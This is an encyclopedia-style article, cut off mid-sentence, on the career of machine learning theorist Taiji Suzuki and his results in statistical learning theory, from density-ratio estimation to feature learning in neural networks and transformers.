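# Taiji Suzuki: career and research in statistical learning theory

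## Education, academic posts and the RIKEN team

Taiji Suzuki (鈴木 大慈) is a machine learning theorist. He holds a chair in mathematical informatics at the University of Tokyo and directs the Deep Learning Theory Team at RIKEN AIP, Japan's national AI research centre. His field is statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a method trained on limited data will predict new data. Since the late 2010s he has mostly applied it to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

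The question running through this research is why deep learning works. Suzuki (2023) asks it directly in the lecture slides *深層学習理論のフロンティア* ("Frontiers of deep learning theory"). The question arises because, by a standard statistical argument, networks of the usual size should predict badly.

### Overfitting, convergence rates and kernels

Suppose that a quantity y equals x, and that an instrument measures y with an error of half a unit, up or down. Measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5. A cubic polynomial has four adjustable coefficients, so it can pass through all four points exactly. The best-fitting straight line misses the two end points by 0.2 and the two middle points by 0.6. At x = 4, where the true value is 4, the line gives 3.5 and the cubic gives −3.5.

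The cubic overfits because it reproduces the noise in the measurements along with the signal. A flat line at the average of the data, 1.5, underfits because it is too simple to follow the trend, and at x = 4 it is off by 2.5. All three models should be judged by their generalization error, the error a trained model makes on data it has not seen. The error on the four original points is a poor guide to this. Suzuki calls overfitting dangerous because the fit looks good at first sight.

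The cubic had as many coefficients as there were data points. Deep networks often have far more parameters than training examples, yet many of them predict well. Suzuki's working hypothesis is that a trained network has many fewer effective degrees of freedom than parameters, but it is hard to find the right way to count them.

Theorists compare methods by their convergence rate, which is how fast the error falls as the number of examples n grows. A short derivation in the slides shows where such rates come from. The target function is made of infinitely many simple components, and the model uses only the first M of them. Omitting the rest produces an error called the bias, which shrinks as M^(−a), where a is large if the later components are tiny. Estimating M coefficients from n noisy examples adds an error of about M/n, called the variance. The model underfits if M is too small and overfits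 if it is too large. The total error is smallest, up to a constant, when bias and variance are equal, which happens at M = n^(1/(1+a)). The error then falls as n^(−a/(1+a)).

With a = 4, the rate is n^(−4/5), so ten times as many examples cut the error by a factor of about 6.3. With a = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2), and the same increase cuts the error by a factor of only about 3.2. Both rates are straight lines on a plot with logarithmic axes. Engineers have measured such lines for large language models and call them scaling laws. Suzuki points out that they also follow from classical learning theory.

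A convergence rate always depends on what one assumes about the target. A method is minimax optimal for a class of problems if no other method, including any not yet invented, can have a better worst-case rate on that class. Minimax optimality implies nothing about data outside the class, and a method with a poor worst case may still do well on the problems people actually have.

Suzuki often compares deep networks with kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. Training a deep network adjusts the features as well as the weights. Suzuki studies what advantage this gives, whether it leads to overfitting, and whether an optimization procedure can find good features.

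### Degrees and posts

Suzuki has spent his whole career at the University of Tokyo, except for four years at another Tokyo university. According to *鈴木 大慈*, his profile on the Japanese researcher database researchmap, he graduated from the Department of Mathematical Engineering and Information Physics in 2004, took a master's degree in mathematical informatics in 2006 and received his doctorate in March 2009. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), a public funding agency, supported his doctoral studies with a research fellowship from 2006, according to its prize announcement *第22回（令和７（2025）年度）日本学術振興会賞の受賞者決定* (2025), which also gives his year of birth as 1981 and his home as Tokyo. In the Japan Statistical Society's newsletter, *日本統計学会会報 No. 173* (2017), Suzuki particularly thanked Fumiyasu Komaki for guiding him as a student at the University of Tokyo.

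He stayed on as an assistant professor in 2009. In 2013 he moved to the Tokyo Institute of Technology as an associate professor of mathematical and computing sciences. RIKEN made him head of its new deep learning theory team in 2016, a role he has held since alongside his university posts. He returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in 2017 and became a full professor in 2024.

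A project for the Japan Science and Technology Agency overlapped with these moves, running from October 2014 to March 2018. Suzuki's final report, *統合的統計モデリングの数理基盤と方法論* ("Mathematical foundations and methodology of integrated statistical modelling"), describes the project's aim as a modelling method for modelling. Analysts choose a statistical model for each new dataset by trial and error. Suzuki wanted to find regularities in these choices so that the data could determine part of the choice.

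### Density ratios, multiple kernels and tensors

Suzuki came to neural networks fairly late. His early work includes a long collaboration with Masashi Sugiyama, then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and Takafumi Kanamori, then at Nagoya University, on estimating the ratio of two probability densities. This ratio can help when two populations differ. For example, if a hospital trains a model on its own patients and a second hospital with older patients wants to use it, one remedy is to weight each training patient by the density ratio, which measures how common that kind of patient is at the second hospital relative to the first.

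In *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* (2009), Sugiyama, Kanamori, Suzuki and colleagues advise against estimating the ratio of two densities by estimating each one and dividing. They appeal to Vapnik's principle that one should avoid solving a harder problem as an intermediate step, since estimating a density is often harder than the original task. Dividing also turns a small error in a small denominator into a large error in the ratio.

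Least squares offers a way round. Write p and q for the two densities, r = p/q for the ratio, and s for a candidate estimate of r. The average squared error of s, taken over the population q, expands as

E_q[(s − r)²] = E_q[s²] − 2·E_p[s] + constant,

because multiplying by r turns an average over q into an average over p. The constant does not depend on s. The other two terms are ordinary averages, and a sample from each population is enough to estimate them. So one can minimize the error in the ratio without estimating either density. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of Kernel-Based Least-Squares Density-Ratio Estimation*, studied a version in which s is a kernel model, and in their experiments it compared favourably with other kernel-based estimators.

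The three then wrote a 329-page monograph on the subject, *Density Ratio Estimation in Machine Learning* (2012). In the reading guide *確率密度比に基づく機械学習* ("Machine learning based on density ratios"), Yamada calls the book the bible of density-ratio research and says that it covers almost every result up to 2011. Yamada's homepage was on the server of Sugiyama's laboratory, so this is a friendly judgement. The uses listed in the guide do explain the interest in density ratios, which researchers have applied to adapting a model to a new population, detecting outliers, spotting when a data stream changes, and causal inference.

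Suzuki recounts in the Japan Statistical Society newsletter that a separate line of work began while he and Ryota Tomioka, then an assistant professor at the University of Tokyo, were building a fast algorithm for multiple kernel learning. The accuracy of a kernel method depends heavily on the choice of kernel, the function that fixes its features. Multiple kernel learning starts from many candidate kernels and uses the data to decide how to combine them. It usually uses an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the kernels' contributions and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Suzuki and Tomioka noticed that their algorithm ran faster when they added an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared size, to the L1 penalty. They tried the mixture on a range of datasets purely to save computing time and found that it also predicted better on nearly all of them.

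Suzuki looked for the reason in the theory of convergence rates. In 2013, he and Sugiyama showed that the mixed penalty has a smaller error bound than the pure L1 penalty when the true function is smooth. The bounds are minimax optimal for the function classes considered, so they are not just loose estimates of each method's error.

Suzuki next worked on tensors, which are tables with more than two directions, such as ratings by user, product and month. A tensor of low rank is a sum of a few simple products. Existing methods flattened the tensor into a matrix and solved a convex problem, which is convenient because it has no misleading local solutions, but researchers already knew that the resulting error misses the minimax rate. Suzuki's 2015 alternative kept the sum-of-products form and used a Bayesian estimator, which starts from a probability distribution over possible answers and updates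 it with the data. It nearly attains the minimax rate even when the tensor is huge and there are few observations. In both projects Suzuki théoretically compared a fairly rigid method with one that better fits the structure of the target, as he later did with kernel methods and deep networks.

Suzuki also published two Japanese textbooks in the same years, both in Kodansha's series for machine learning professionals. In *確率的最適化* ("Stochastic optimization"), Suzuki (2015) explains how to train a model by updating it on a few randomly chosen examples at a time, which takes far less computation than going through the whole dataset for every step. The book is only 164 pages long but keeps most of the proofs, and it covers methods from basic stochastic gradient descent to those that split the work across many machines. Suzuki wrote the second book, a broader 2016 text on continuous optimization,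 with Kanamori, Ichiro Takeuchi and Issei Sato. It covers topics from gradient and Newton methods to support vector machines and optimization over matrices.

Suzuki has continued to teach optimization in close connection with statistics. In his 2020 lecture course *機械学習における最適化理論と学習理論的側面* ("Optimization theory in machine learning and its learning-theoretic aspects"), he gives one goal as designing optimization methods with generalization error in mind. An algorithm that drives the training error to zero as fast as possible may only overfit sooner.

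### The RIKEN team and the main co-authors

The team's research covers more than the deep learning theory in its name. RIKEN AIP lists three subjects for it: statistical learning theory for many kinds of learning systems, including deep learning; efficient optimization for large datasets; and high-dimensional statistics, which deals with data that have very many variables. The team also tries to turn theory into new methods. For example, one of the main papers listed on RIKEN's *深層学習理論チーム* page presents a technique for compressing trained networks. Suzuki reports that it shrank VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, by 94 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

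In mid-2026 the team had 23 members, including Suzuki. Sho Sonoda was a senior research scientist and Wei Huang was a research scientist. Nine members were visiting scientists, including Kanamori, who co-authored the density-ratio book, and the statisticians Hironori Fujisawa and Noboru Murata. Several others were trainees or part-time workers, so the team had few permanent members.

Suzuki has repeatedly worked with four co-authors in his research on neural networks. Atsushi Nitanda, a former visiting researcher with the team, and Denny Wu each co-wrote four of the ten main papers on RIKEN's list. Much of their joint work concerns how the neurons of a very wide network move during training. Kazusato Oko, formerly a part-time worker on the team and later a trainee, co-wrote three of the ten papers, including one on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Juno Kim, another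 former part-time worker, wrote with Suzuki about transformers, the networks behind today's language models, including how they learn a new task from examples in their input.

### Honours and service

Suzuki's prizes reflect the change in his research subject. He was one of three researchers to receive the Japan Statistical Society's research achievement award in 2017. Explaining the award in *日本統計学会会報 No. 172* (2017), the society cited his estimation theory for high-dimensional data with complex structure, especially for sparse kernel models and low-rank tensors, and credited him with carrying statistical theory into neighbouring fields such as machine learning. Of the five main works it named, three are on multiple kernel learning, one is on tensors, and one is the 2015 textbook; none is about neural networks.

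In April 2020, Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) gave Suzuki its Young Scientists' Prize for research in statistical learning theory aimed at explaining the principles of deep learning. The Japanese Neural Network Society gave a 2021 paper award to Suzuki and Satoshi Hayakawa for an article on when deep networks outperform simpler estimators.

The same year, Nitanda and Suzuki won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, for a proof about how fast very wide neural networks can learn. It is Suzuki's best-known honour from abroad. According to RIKEN AIP (2021), the conference received 2,997 submissions, accepted 860 and gave eight awards.

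In December 2025 JSPS announced that Suzuki had won the JSPS Prize, which goes each year to at most 25 researchers, normally under 45, from all fields of scholarship. There were 496 candidates that year. The prize carries 1.1 million yen and recognized work with the official English title "Development of Fundamental Theories for Deep Foundation Models". Foundation models are large networks that serve as a base for many tasks. JSPS credits Suzuki with starting from the idea that these models are effective because of feature learning, in which a network adjusts its internal features to the data during training. It says he used this idea to build theories of why deep models have an advantage, how they change during training, and how they reason at test time, when a trained model is answering a query. JSPS also sees value in giving an academic foundation to a technology whose development is led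 by industry.

According to the biography in AISTATS's *Keynote* (2026), Suzuki has served as an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a group of submissions, at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AISTATS. The biography also lists the post of program chair at the 2019 Asian Conference on Machine Learning and an editorial post at the *Annals of Statistics*, a leading journal in mathematical statistics. Suzuki gave a keynote on 4 May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference that brings together machine learning and statistics.

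## Why deep networks can learn more efficiently than kernel methods

In *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (2018), which he presented at ICLR in 2019, Suzuki expressed the contrast between fixed and learned features as a difference in convergence rates. He studied networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. He showed that, on certain classes of functions, the best-fitting deep network has a faster worst-case rate than any kernel method can have.

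### Functions that are rough in places

The classes in question are Besov spaces, which sort functions by how much they change over short distances. Take the difference between a function's values at points a small step h apart, measure the average size of that difference over the whole domain, and see how fast it shrinks with h. If it shrinks like h^s, the function has smoothness s. For larger s the definition uses differences of differences, so that changes of slope count too. A second number, p, sets the kind of average. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average size, and as p grows the largest differences dominate, until p = ∞ simply takes the maximum. (A third number, q, makes a finer adjustment that does not affect the rates below.)

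Suppose a function is 0 below x = 1/2 and 1 from there on. Its values at x and x + h differ by 1 on a stretch of length h and agree everywhere else. The maximum difference is 1 however small h is, so with p = ∞ the function has smoothness 0. The average difference is h, so with p = 1 it has smoothness 1. Similarly, a function with a sharp corner, such as |x − 1/2|, has smoothness 1 with p = ∞ and 2 with p = 1. A Besov space with small p therefore contains functions that are smooth almost everywhere and rough in a few places, such as the brightness of a photograph along a line that crosses the edge of an object.

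Suzuki proved that a deep network with d-dimensional inputs attains the minimax optimal rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to a factor of (log n)². Kernel ridge regression, the standard kernel method, is a linear estimator, meaning that its predictions are weighted sums of the observed outputs y. Nearest-neighbour averaging is another. In one dimension, no linear estimator can have a better worst-case rate than n^(−(2s−v)/(2s+1−v)), where v = 2/p − 1 if p is between 1 and 2, and v = 0 if p is larger. Statisticians had established this limit by 2002, and Suzuki contributed the matching analysis of deep networks.

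With s = 2, p = 1 and one input dimension, the class that allows corners, the rates are n^(−4/5) for deep networks and n^(−3/4) for linear estimators, a modest gap. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 5,600 times as many examples with a deep network and at least 10,000 times as many with a linear estimator. With s = p = q = 1, the rates are n^(−2/3) and n^(−1/2), so cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as many examples with a deep network and 10,000 times as many with a linear estimator.

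### Why adaptive resolution matters

Suzuki's proof builds the target function out of N small bumps, each with its own position and width. Suppose the target has one corner and the bumps sit on an even grid with spacing 1/N. Near the corner, the approximation is off by about 1/N over a stretch of length about 1/N, so the total squared error is about N^(−3). Adding narrow bumps next to the corner reduces this error. Each halving of the spacing there takes only a handful of extra bumps and divides the corner's squared error by eight. After a few halvings, most of the remaining error comes from the smooth part of the target and is about N^(−4).

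The rates come from balancing bias and variance, as described in the previous section. A bias of N^(−4) gives a rate of n^(−4/5), and a bias of N^(−3) gives n^(−3/4).

A ReLU network can use the better arrangement because a small subnetwork can reproduce a bump to high precision, with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the precision. The whole approximation consists of N such subnetworks side by side, and their weights set each bump's position and width. Fitting the weights to the data therefore also fits the resolution to the data. A linear estimator cannot do this because the weights in its sum may depend in any way on the inputs x but not on the outputs y, and the corner can be located only from the outputs.

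Adaptive methods in general, including deep networks, have this advantage. Suzuki notes that wavelet shrinkage, an older technique that expands the data in localized waves and discards or shrinks the small coefficients, also attains the optimal rate in one dimension over much of the same range. The gap disappears when p is 2 or more, because the roughness is then spread too evenly for local resolution to help.

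### Non-convex classes

Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, gave a more general explanation of why linear estimators perform worse than deep networks. Suppose a linear estimator has an expected squared error of at most E on each of two functions, f and g. Its predictions are linear in the outputs, so for the same inputs and noise, its error on the average function, (f + g)/2, is the average of its errors on f and g. Because squaring is convex, the expected squared error on the average function is also at most E.

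The same argument works for averages of any number of functions. So a linear estimator's worst case on a class is no better than its worst case on the class's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. A convex class is the same as its hull, but if a class is far from convex, its hull may be much harder to learn than the class itself.

Functions with a single jump are a simple example. The average of a thousand of them, with jumps in different places, is a staircase with a thousand small steps, and such staircases can approximate any function whose total rise and fall is limited. No linear estimator can achieve a better rate than n^(−1/2) on that larger class, so none can do so on single-jump functions either. Hayakawa and Suzuki proved that a deep network attains n^(−1) on single-jump functions, up to logarithmic factors.

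Those factors are large, however. The network's bound is proportional to (log n)³/n, and at n = 10,000, (log n)³ is about 780. If the constants in the two bounds were equal, the network's bound would be smaller only above about 25 million examples. The network's actual error may be far below its bound, but the theorem does not guarantee an advantage at ordinary sample sizes.

Hayakawa and Suzuki argue that real data often form non-convex classes of this kind. For instance, one person's speech is roughly a combination of a few sounds characteristic of that person, but an average of many people's speech is not. They extended the result from jumps to sparse combinations of wavelets and found that the network's advantage grows as the combinations become sparser. The convex-hull argument also covers several cases that other researchers had treated separately, including functions made of smooth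 pieces with sharp boundaries.

### The curse of dimensionality

The rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) becomes much slower as the number of inputs d grows, because d appears in the denominator of the exponent. For functions with smoothness 2 in every direction and 100 inputs, the rate is n^(−1/26), so halving the error takes 2^26, or about 67 million, times as many examples. This is the curse of dimensionality. Because the rate is minimax optimal, no method can achieve a faster one over that class, and improving on it requires stronger assumptions about the target function.

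Suzuki tried one such assumption, mixed smoothness, in the ICLR paper. It limits how fast the function can change when several inputs vary together. With two inputs, for example, the function must be differentiable twice in each, four times in all. Deep networks then attain a rate of n^(−2s/(2s+1)) times a power of log n. The main exponent no longer depends on the dimension d, but the power of the logarithm does, so the logarithmic factor can be large when d is large.

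A later assumption is easier to connect with real data. Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, let the smoothness differ between directions. The correct label of an image hardly changes if the picture shifts slightly to one side, for example, so the target function is nearly constant in that direction. If the smoothness in direction j is β_j, the quantity that matters is

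β̃ = 1/(1/β_1 + 1/β_2 + ... + 1/β_d),

and the deep network's rate is n^(−2β̃/(2β̃+1)), again up to logarithms. Very smooth directions add almost nothing to the sum. If one of 100 directions has smoothness 2 and each of the other 99 has smoothness 198, then β̃ = 1 and the rate is n^(−2/3). Halving the error now takes fewer than three times as many examples.

Earlier theories avoided the curse of dimensionality by assuming that the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. Suzuki and Nitanda point out that this assumption fails if the inputs contain even a little noise. They instead make an assumption about the target function, which still holds when the inputs are noisy.

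They also compared deep networks with linear estimators on targets that vary along only one, unknown direction. For smoothness β > 1 and p = 1, the network attains the rate n^(−2β/(2β+1)) regardless of the number of inputs, d. Linear estimators can do no better than n^(−(2β+d)/(2β+2d)). With β = 2 and 100 inputs, the exponents are 0.80 and about 0.51, and the second approaches 0.5 as d grows. The first layer of a network can rotate the coordinates so that the important direction becomes a single input to the next layer. Kernel methods have no such layer. All these rates omit constant factors, which may grow with d.

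### Training and the neural tangent kernel

Every result so far assumes that training finds the network with the smallest squared error on the data among all networks with a limited number of nonzero weights. Finding it means searching over which weights to keep, a combinatorial problem that nobody solves exactly for networks of realistic size. Suzuki calls the bound "ideal" for this reason, and Suzuki and Nitanda list this assumption as the main limitation of their work. The theorems show that a good network exists and that the data are enough to identify it, but gradient descent might not find it.

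In *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, which won the ICLR award, Nitanda and Suzuki (2020) proved a result about an actual training procedure. The network has two layers and M neurons, and its output is a sum over the neurons divided by √M. At each step, the algorithm draws a fresh example and moves the weights slightly to reduce the squared error on it, while a penalty pulls them back towards their random starting values. After T steps, and hence T examples, the algorithm returns the average of all the weights it has passed through.

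When M is very large, training barely has to change each weight. A change in one weight alters the output in proportion to 1/√M, so if each of the M weights shifts by about 1/√M in a helpful direction, the output changes by an amount of order 1. Over such small changes the output is almost linear in the weights, so training amounts to fitting a weighted sum of fixed features, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. This is a kernel method whose kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.

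Several groups had already used the NTK to prove that gradient descent drives the training error to zero. Their proofs relied on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values on the training examples. This eigenvalue shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, which spoils the resulting bounds on generalization error. Nitanda and Suzuki avoided it by comparing the network with the corresponding kernel model trained on the same examples. They proved that if the network is wide enough, the two give nearly the same predictions at all T training steps, on new inputs as well as on the training data. The network therefore converges at the kernel model's known rate.

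That rate is T^(−2rβ/(2rβ+1)), where the kernel's i-th eigenvalue shrinks like i^(−β), with β > 1, and r, between 1/2 and 1, describes how well the target fits the kernel. The kernel splits any function into components that it learns at different speeds, and r is large if the target consists mainly of the fast ones. With β = 2, the rate is T^(−2/3) for r = 1/2 and T^(−4/5) for r = 1. The rate is always faster than the T^(−1/2) of earlier work, and it is minimax optimal for targets of this type.

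In a small experiment, Nitanda and Suzuki built targets to suit the kernel of the first layer, the second layer or both, and then trained one layer or both. Learning was much slower when they trained only the layer whose kernel did not suit the target, while training both layers worked well on every target.

The theorem requires a width that grows exponentially with T, far beyond any real network, although Nitanda and Suzuki say that they were not trying to reduce it. A more basic limitation is that the features barely change during training. The network matches the best kernel method on targets that suit the kernel, but no method can do better on those targets, so the network cannot have an advantage there. The Besov results do show an advantage over kernel methods, but not for a practical training algorithm like the one in the NTK result. Proving an advantage for a practical algorithm requires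 theories in which the features move during training, which Suzuki worked on later.

### Compression and effective size

Many practical networks fit neither description, because they have millions of nonzero weights that move freely during training. A standard bound on the gap between training and test error grows as the square root of the ratio of parameters to training examples. The image-recognition network VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images. The ratio is over 100, so the bound is about 10, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

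A much smaller network can often replace a trained one and give nearly the same outputs. Compression bounds therefore use the smaller network's size, which measures complexity better than the original's size. Early versions guaranteed only the smaller network's performance, so they did not explain why the original network works.

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura closed this gap in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019). They write the large network as the small network plus a remainder. The small network has few parameters, so its training and test errors must be close. They prove that the remainder, which is small on the training data, must also be small on new data, so it can add little to the difference between training and test error.

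Suzuki and his co-authors applied this to networks whose weight matrices are close to low rank, so a few directions carry most of each matrix's effect. The main term of the bound then grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of connections between them. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is 10,000 instead of about 10 million. They found in experiments that trained networks have nearly low-rank weights, but they did not prove that training produces them. The bound explains good generalization only when the weights are close to low rank.

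*Spectral Pruning* (Suzuki, Abe and colleagues, 2018) had already turned similar ideas into a practical compression method. Its algorithm passes the training data through the network and records how the neurons in each layer vary together. It then looks for a small set of neurons from which linear regression can reconstruct the others and the signal to the next layer. For instance, if two neurons always give the same output, the algorithm can remove one and compensate by adding its outgoing weights to the other's. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so the algorithm adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever helps most.

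The theory behind it gives one way to count a network's effective degrees of freedom. Let μ_1, μ_2, ... be the eigenvalues of a layer's covariance matrix, which measure how much the neurons vary in each independent direction. For a tolerance λ, the degrees of freedom are the sum of μ_j/(μ_j + λ). A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if μ_j is far above λ and almost 0 if it is far below. Eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.01 with λ = 1 give about 1.9, so this layer of three neurons has an effective size of about two. In experiments, the eigenvalues fell much faster for a network trained on handwritten digits than for one trained on small colour photographs, and the error from compressing the digit network was about 100 times smaller.

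The pruning of VGG-16 gave these results on ImageNet:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-16 | 138.34 | 68.34% |
| Convolutional layers pruned | 131.44 | 70.42% |
| Also with fully connected layers replaced | 8.32 | 67.54% |
| ThiNet, a rival method, at the same size | 8.32 | 67.34% |

The network shrank from 138.34 million to 8.32 million parameters, a 94 per cent reduction, and by the paper's figures its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Suzuki has reported the reduction as coming without loss of accuracy. Spectral pruning removed only about 7 million of the parameters. The researchers removed the other 123 million by replacing the network's large final layers with a simple averaging step, as ThiNet's developers had also done.

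The results for ResNet-50, a more compact network, are better evidence for the method. Suzuki and colleagues cut it from 25.56 to 12.38 million parameters, and accuracy went from 72.89 to 72.99 per cent. ThiNet reached 71.01 per cent at the same size. These figures depend on retraining after pruning, which the theorem does not cover. In a separate test on ResNet-50, accuracy was 66 per cent straight after pruning and 74 per cent after retraining.

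The VGG-16 result is now mainly of historical interest. *DADP* (2026) presents a pruning method that removes up to 92 per cent of VGG-16's weights while preserving its accuracy. The test used CIFAR-10, a much easier task with ten categories instead of ImageNet's thousand, so comparing the two percentages does not show which method is better.

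## How networks and transformers learn features

To prove that feature learning gives practical training an advantage over kernel methods, Suzuki and his co-authors needed settings where the features change substantially but the mathematics stays manageable.

### One gradient step

Experiments had suggested that networks stop behaving like kernel methods early in training, especially when the steps are large. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022), which Suzuki co-wrote, analysed only the first step.

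Their network feeds d inputs to N neurons. Neuron i computes σ(w_i·x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the second layer adds the results, weighted by a_i. All weights start at random values. Training takes one gradient step on the first-layer weights w_i and then fits the second layer by ridge regression on fresh examples. Without the gradient step, this would be a kernel method with random features, so any difference in error between the two comes from that step.

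The target is a single-index model, y = g(β·x) plus noise, which depends on the input x only through one unknown direction β. The inputs are Gaussian, and the number of examples n grows in proportion to d and N. Under these conditions, the standard kernel methods, including the neural tangent kernel, can learn only the linear part of the target. If g is the error function erf, an S-shaped curve, a straight line accounts for about 91 per cent of its variance, and these methods cannot learn the other 9 per cent.

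The first gradient has a simple form. The network's initial output is close to zero, so its error on each example is about −y. The step therefore moves neuron i in proportion to the average over the examples of

a_i · y · σ′(w_i·x) · x.

The slope σ′(w_i·x) consists of an average value, essentially the same for every neuron, and a fluctuation around it. For each neuron, the average value contributes the same vector, the average of y·x, scaled by a multiple that depends on the neuron only through a_i. This part of the gradient matrix has rank one because its columns are all multiples of one vector. Ba and colleagues proved that the fluctuations add only a small remainder, which shrinks relative to the gradient roughly as 1/√n.

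For a single-index target, the average of y·x points roughly along β. The first step therefore pushes all the neurons along the same useful direction, some forwards and some backwards, and the step size determines how much this helps:

- If the step size shrinks to zero as the network grows, the error after ridge regression does not change.
- With a constant step size, the error falls. Each single weight still moves very little, however, and Ba and colleagues proved that the features then predict no better than linear functions of the input with added noise. The network learns the linear part of the target more accurately but none of the rest. The same limit applies after any fixed number of such steps.
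- With a step size of order √N, each weight moves about as far as its initial size, and the network can learn nonlinear targets.

The erf example shows how the large step works. Write z for β·x. A neuron that has moved a distance κ along β computes erf(κz + ξ), where ξ comes from its random starting weights and acts like noise. The average of many such neurons is erf(κz/√3), which equals the target erf(z) when κ = √3. The distances are proportional to the random a_i, so some neurons land close to √3 whatever the exact step size, and ridge regression can give those neurons more weight. The error is then of order d/n, so it can be made arbitrarily small with enough examples per input dimension.

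Ba and colleagues proved this advantage only for particular pairs of activation and target, and they expect that most targets need more than one step. For some targets, the first step gives no information about the direction. If y = z³ − 3z, the average of z·y is 3 − 3 = 0, so the average of y·x is also zero. But the average of z·y³ is 324, so a method that cubes the labels first can find the direction. In his talk *Learning single-index models with neural networks*, Denny Wu describes how ordinary training can achieve something similar. If gradient descent reuses examples, nonlinear functions of y enter the gradient, and about d examples are enough to learn a polynomial target.

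A deployed language model has many layers and is trained on text for a very large number of steps, so this is at most a model of how its training might begin. Ba and colleagues argue that their choice of a width comparable to the number of examples is more realistic than the huge widths in proofs about the neural tangent kernel. They also argue that their choice to fit the second layer on fresh data resembles pretraining a model on one dataset and adapting it to another.

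### Mean-field Langevin dynamics

Suzuki and his co-authors have also analyzed the training of a very wide two-layer network through to its end. In this setup the output is the plain average of the neurons' outputs, so the tiny movements that suffice in the neural tangent kernel regime hardly change it, and the neurons have to move much farther.

The training error of such a network is not convex in its weights. Suppose a network with two neurons, A and B, fits the data well. Swapping the neurons gives another setting of the weights with the same output. Halfway between the two settings, both neurons have the average of A's and B's weights, and the error is usually higher than at either setting.

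The hill disappears if one describes the network by the distribution of its neurons. Both settings are then the same distribution, with half the neurons at A and half at B. An equal mixture of any two distributions describes a network whose output is the average of the two original networks' outputs. The usual measures of error are convex in the output, so the mixed network's error is at most the average of the two original errors. The error is therefore convex in the distribution, which rules out misleading local minima.

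Even when the objective is convex, gradient descent can fall short of the optimum, because each neuron follows the slope at its own position and all of them may miss a region where some are needed. Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds a small random kick to every neuron at every step. In physics, Langevin dynamics means motion under a force and random kicks. The kicks keep some neurons in every region. They also add the term λ·E[log q] to the training objective, where q is the density of neurons and λ is the strength of the noise. This term penalizes concentrated distributions and gives the objective a single best distribution, q*.

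Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved that the objective L then satisfies

L(q_t) − L(q*) ≤ e^(−2αλt) · (L(q_0) − L(q*))

at every time t. Optimization theorists call this linear convergence, because the gap shrinks by the same factor in each unit of time. Earlier proofs required strong regularization or more complicated mathematics. Lénaïc Chizat independently published a similar result for continuous time in the same year. With discrete steps, as on a computer, the gap shrinks in the same way down to a small remainder that depends on the step size.

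The proof compares the neurons' current distribution with the one they would settle into if the forces on them stopped changing. The two coincide at the optimum, and the distance between them gives an upper limit on how far training still has to go. One can estimate this distance without knowing the optimum, as Nitanda and colleagues did in an experiment with 1,000 neurons.

The guarantee can be weak because α can be as small as e^(−c/λ) for some constant c. If c were 1, cutting the noise λ from 0.1 to 0.01 would lengthen the guaranteed training time by a factor of e^90, or about 10^39. The theorem also assumes infinitely many neurons, and the bound then available on the error from using finitely many grew exponentially with training time. Suzuki and others later proved a bound without that growth.

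Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics* that learned features reduce the data needed for the sparse parity problem, which fast optimization alone does not guarantee. Each input consists of d plus or minus signs, and the label is the product of k of them, but the learner does not know which k. If k = 3, any two of the relevant signs together give no information about the label, so the learner has to find all three at once.

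Kernel methods need on the order of d^k examples, where d is the number of inputs. The trained network's error with n examples is of order d/n, so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d, regardless of k. With d = 100 and k = 3, ignoring constants, the network needs 100 examples and kernel methods need a million.

However, the required width and number of steps grow exponentially with d. Trying every choice of three inputs out of 100 would take far less computation, because there are only 161,700 of them. Suzuki and colleagues reduced the computation by halving the noise in stages, which removes the exponential dependence on 1/λ but not on d. In *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning* (2023), Nitanda, Oko and colleagues showed that fewer examples and neurons are enough when the inputs vary most in the directions that determine the label.

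*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports some experimental evidence that noise helps. In tests on sparse parity, a moderate amount of noise let networks begin to succeed with fewer examples.

Feature learning may not be unique to neural networks, however. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proposes a geometric definition of feature learning and finds that LASSO, a linear regression method with an L1 penalty, can also satisfy it.

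The convexity argument does not apply to a language model, because the model's output is not an average over a single population of neurons. Developers also do not normally add Gaussian noise to the weights during training. The reason to use the simplification is that it keeps the objective convex while letting the features change, whereas the neural tangent kernel holds them fixed. Suzuki and colleagues also stress that their guarantees cover networks of finite width trained in discrete steps.

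### In-context learning with shared features

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Theorists usually study a numerical version. The prompt contains n pairs (x_i, y_i) that follow an unknown rule, plus a new input x, and the model must predict the matching y. Proofs of how training produces this ability had covered only a single attention layer doing linear regression.

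Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, placed a two-layer neural network before the attention layer. The network turns each input x into a list of k features, h(x), and the attention layer predicts

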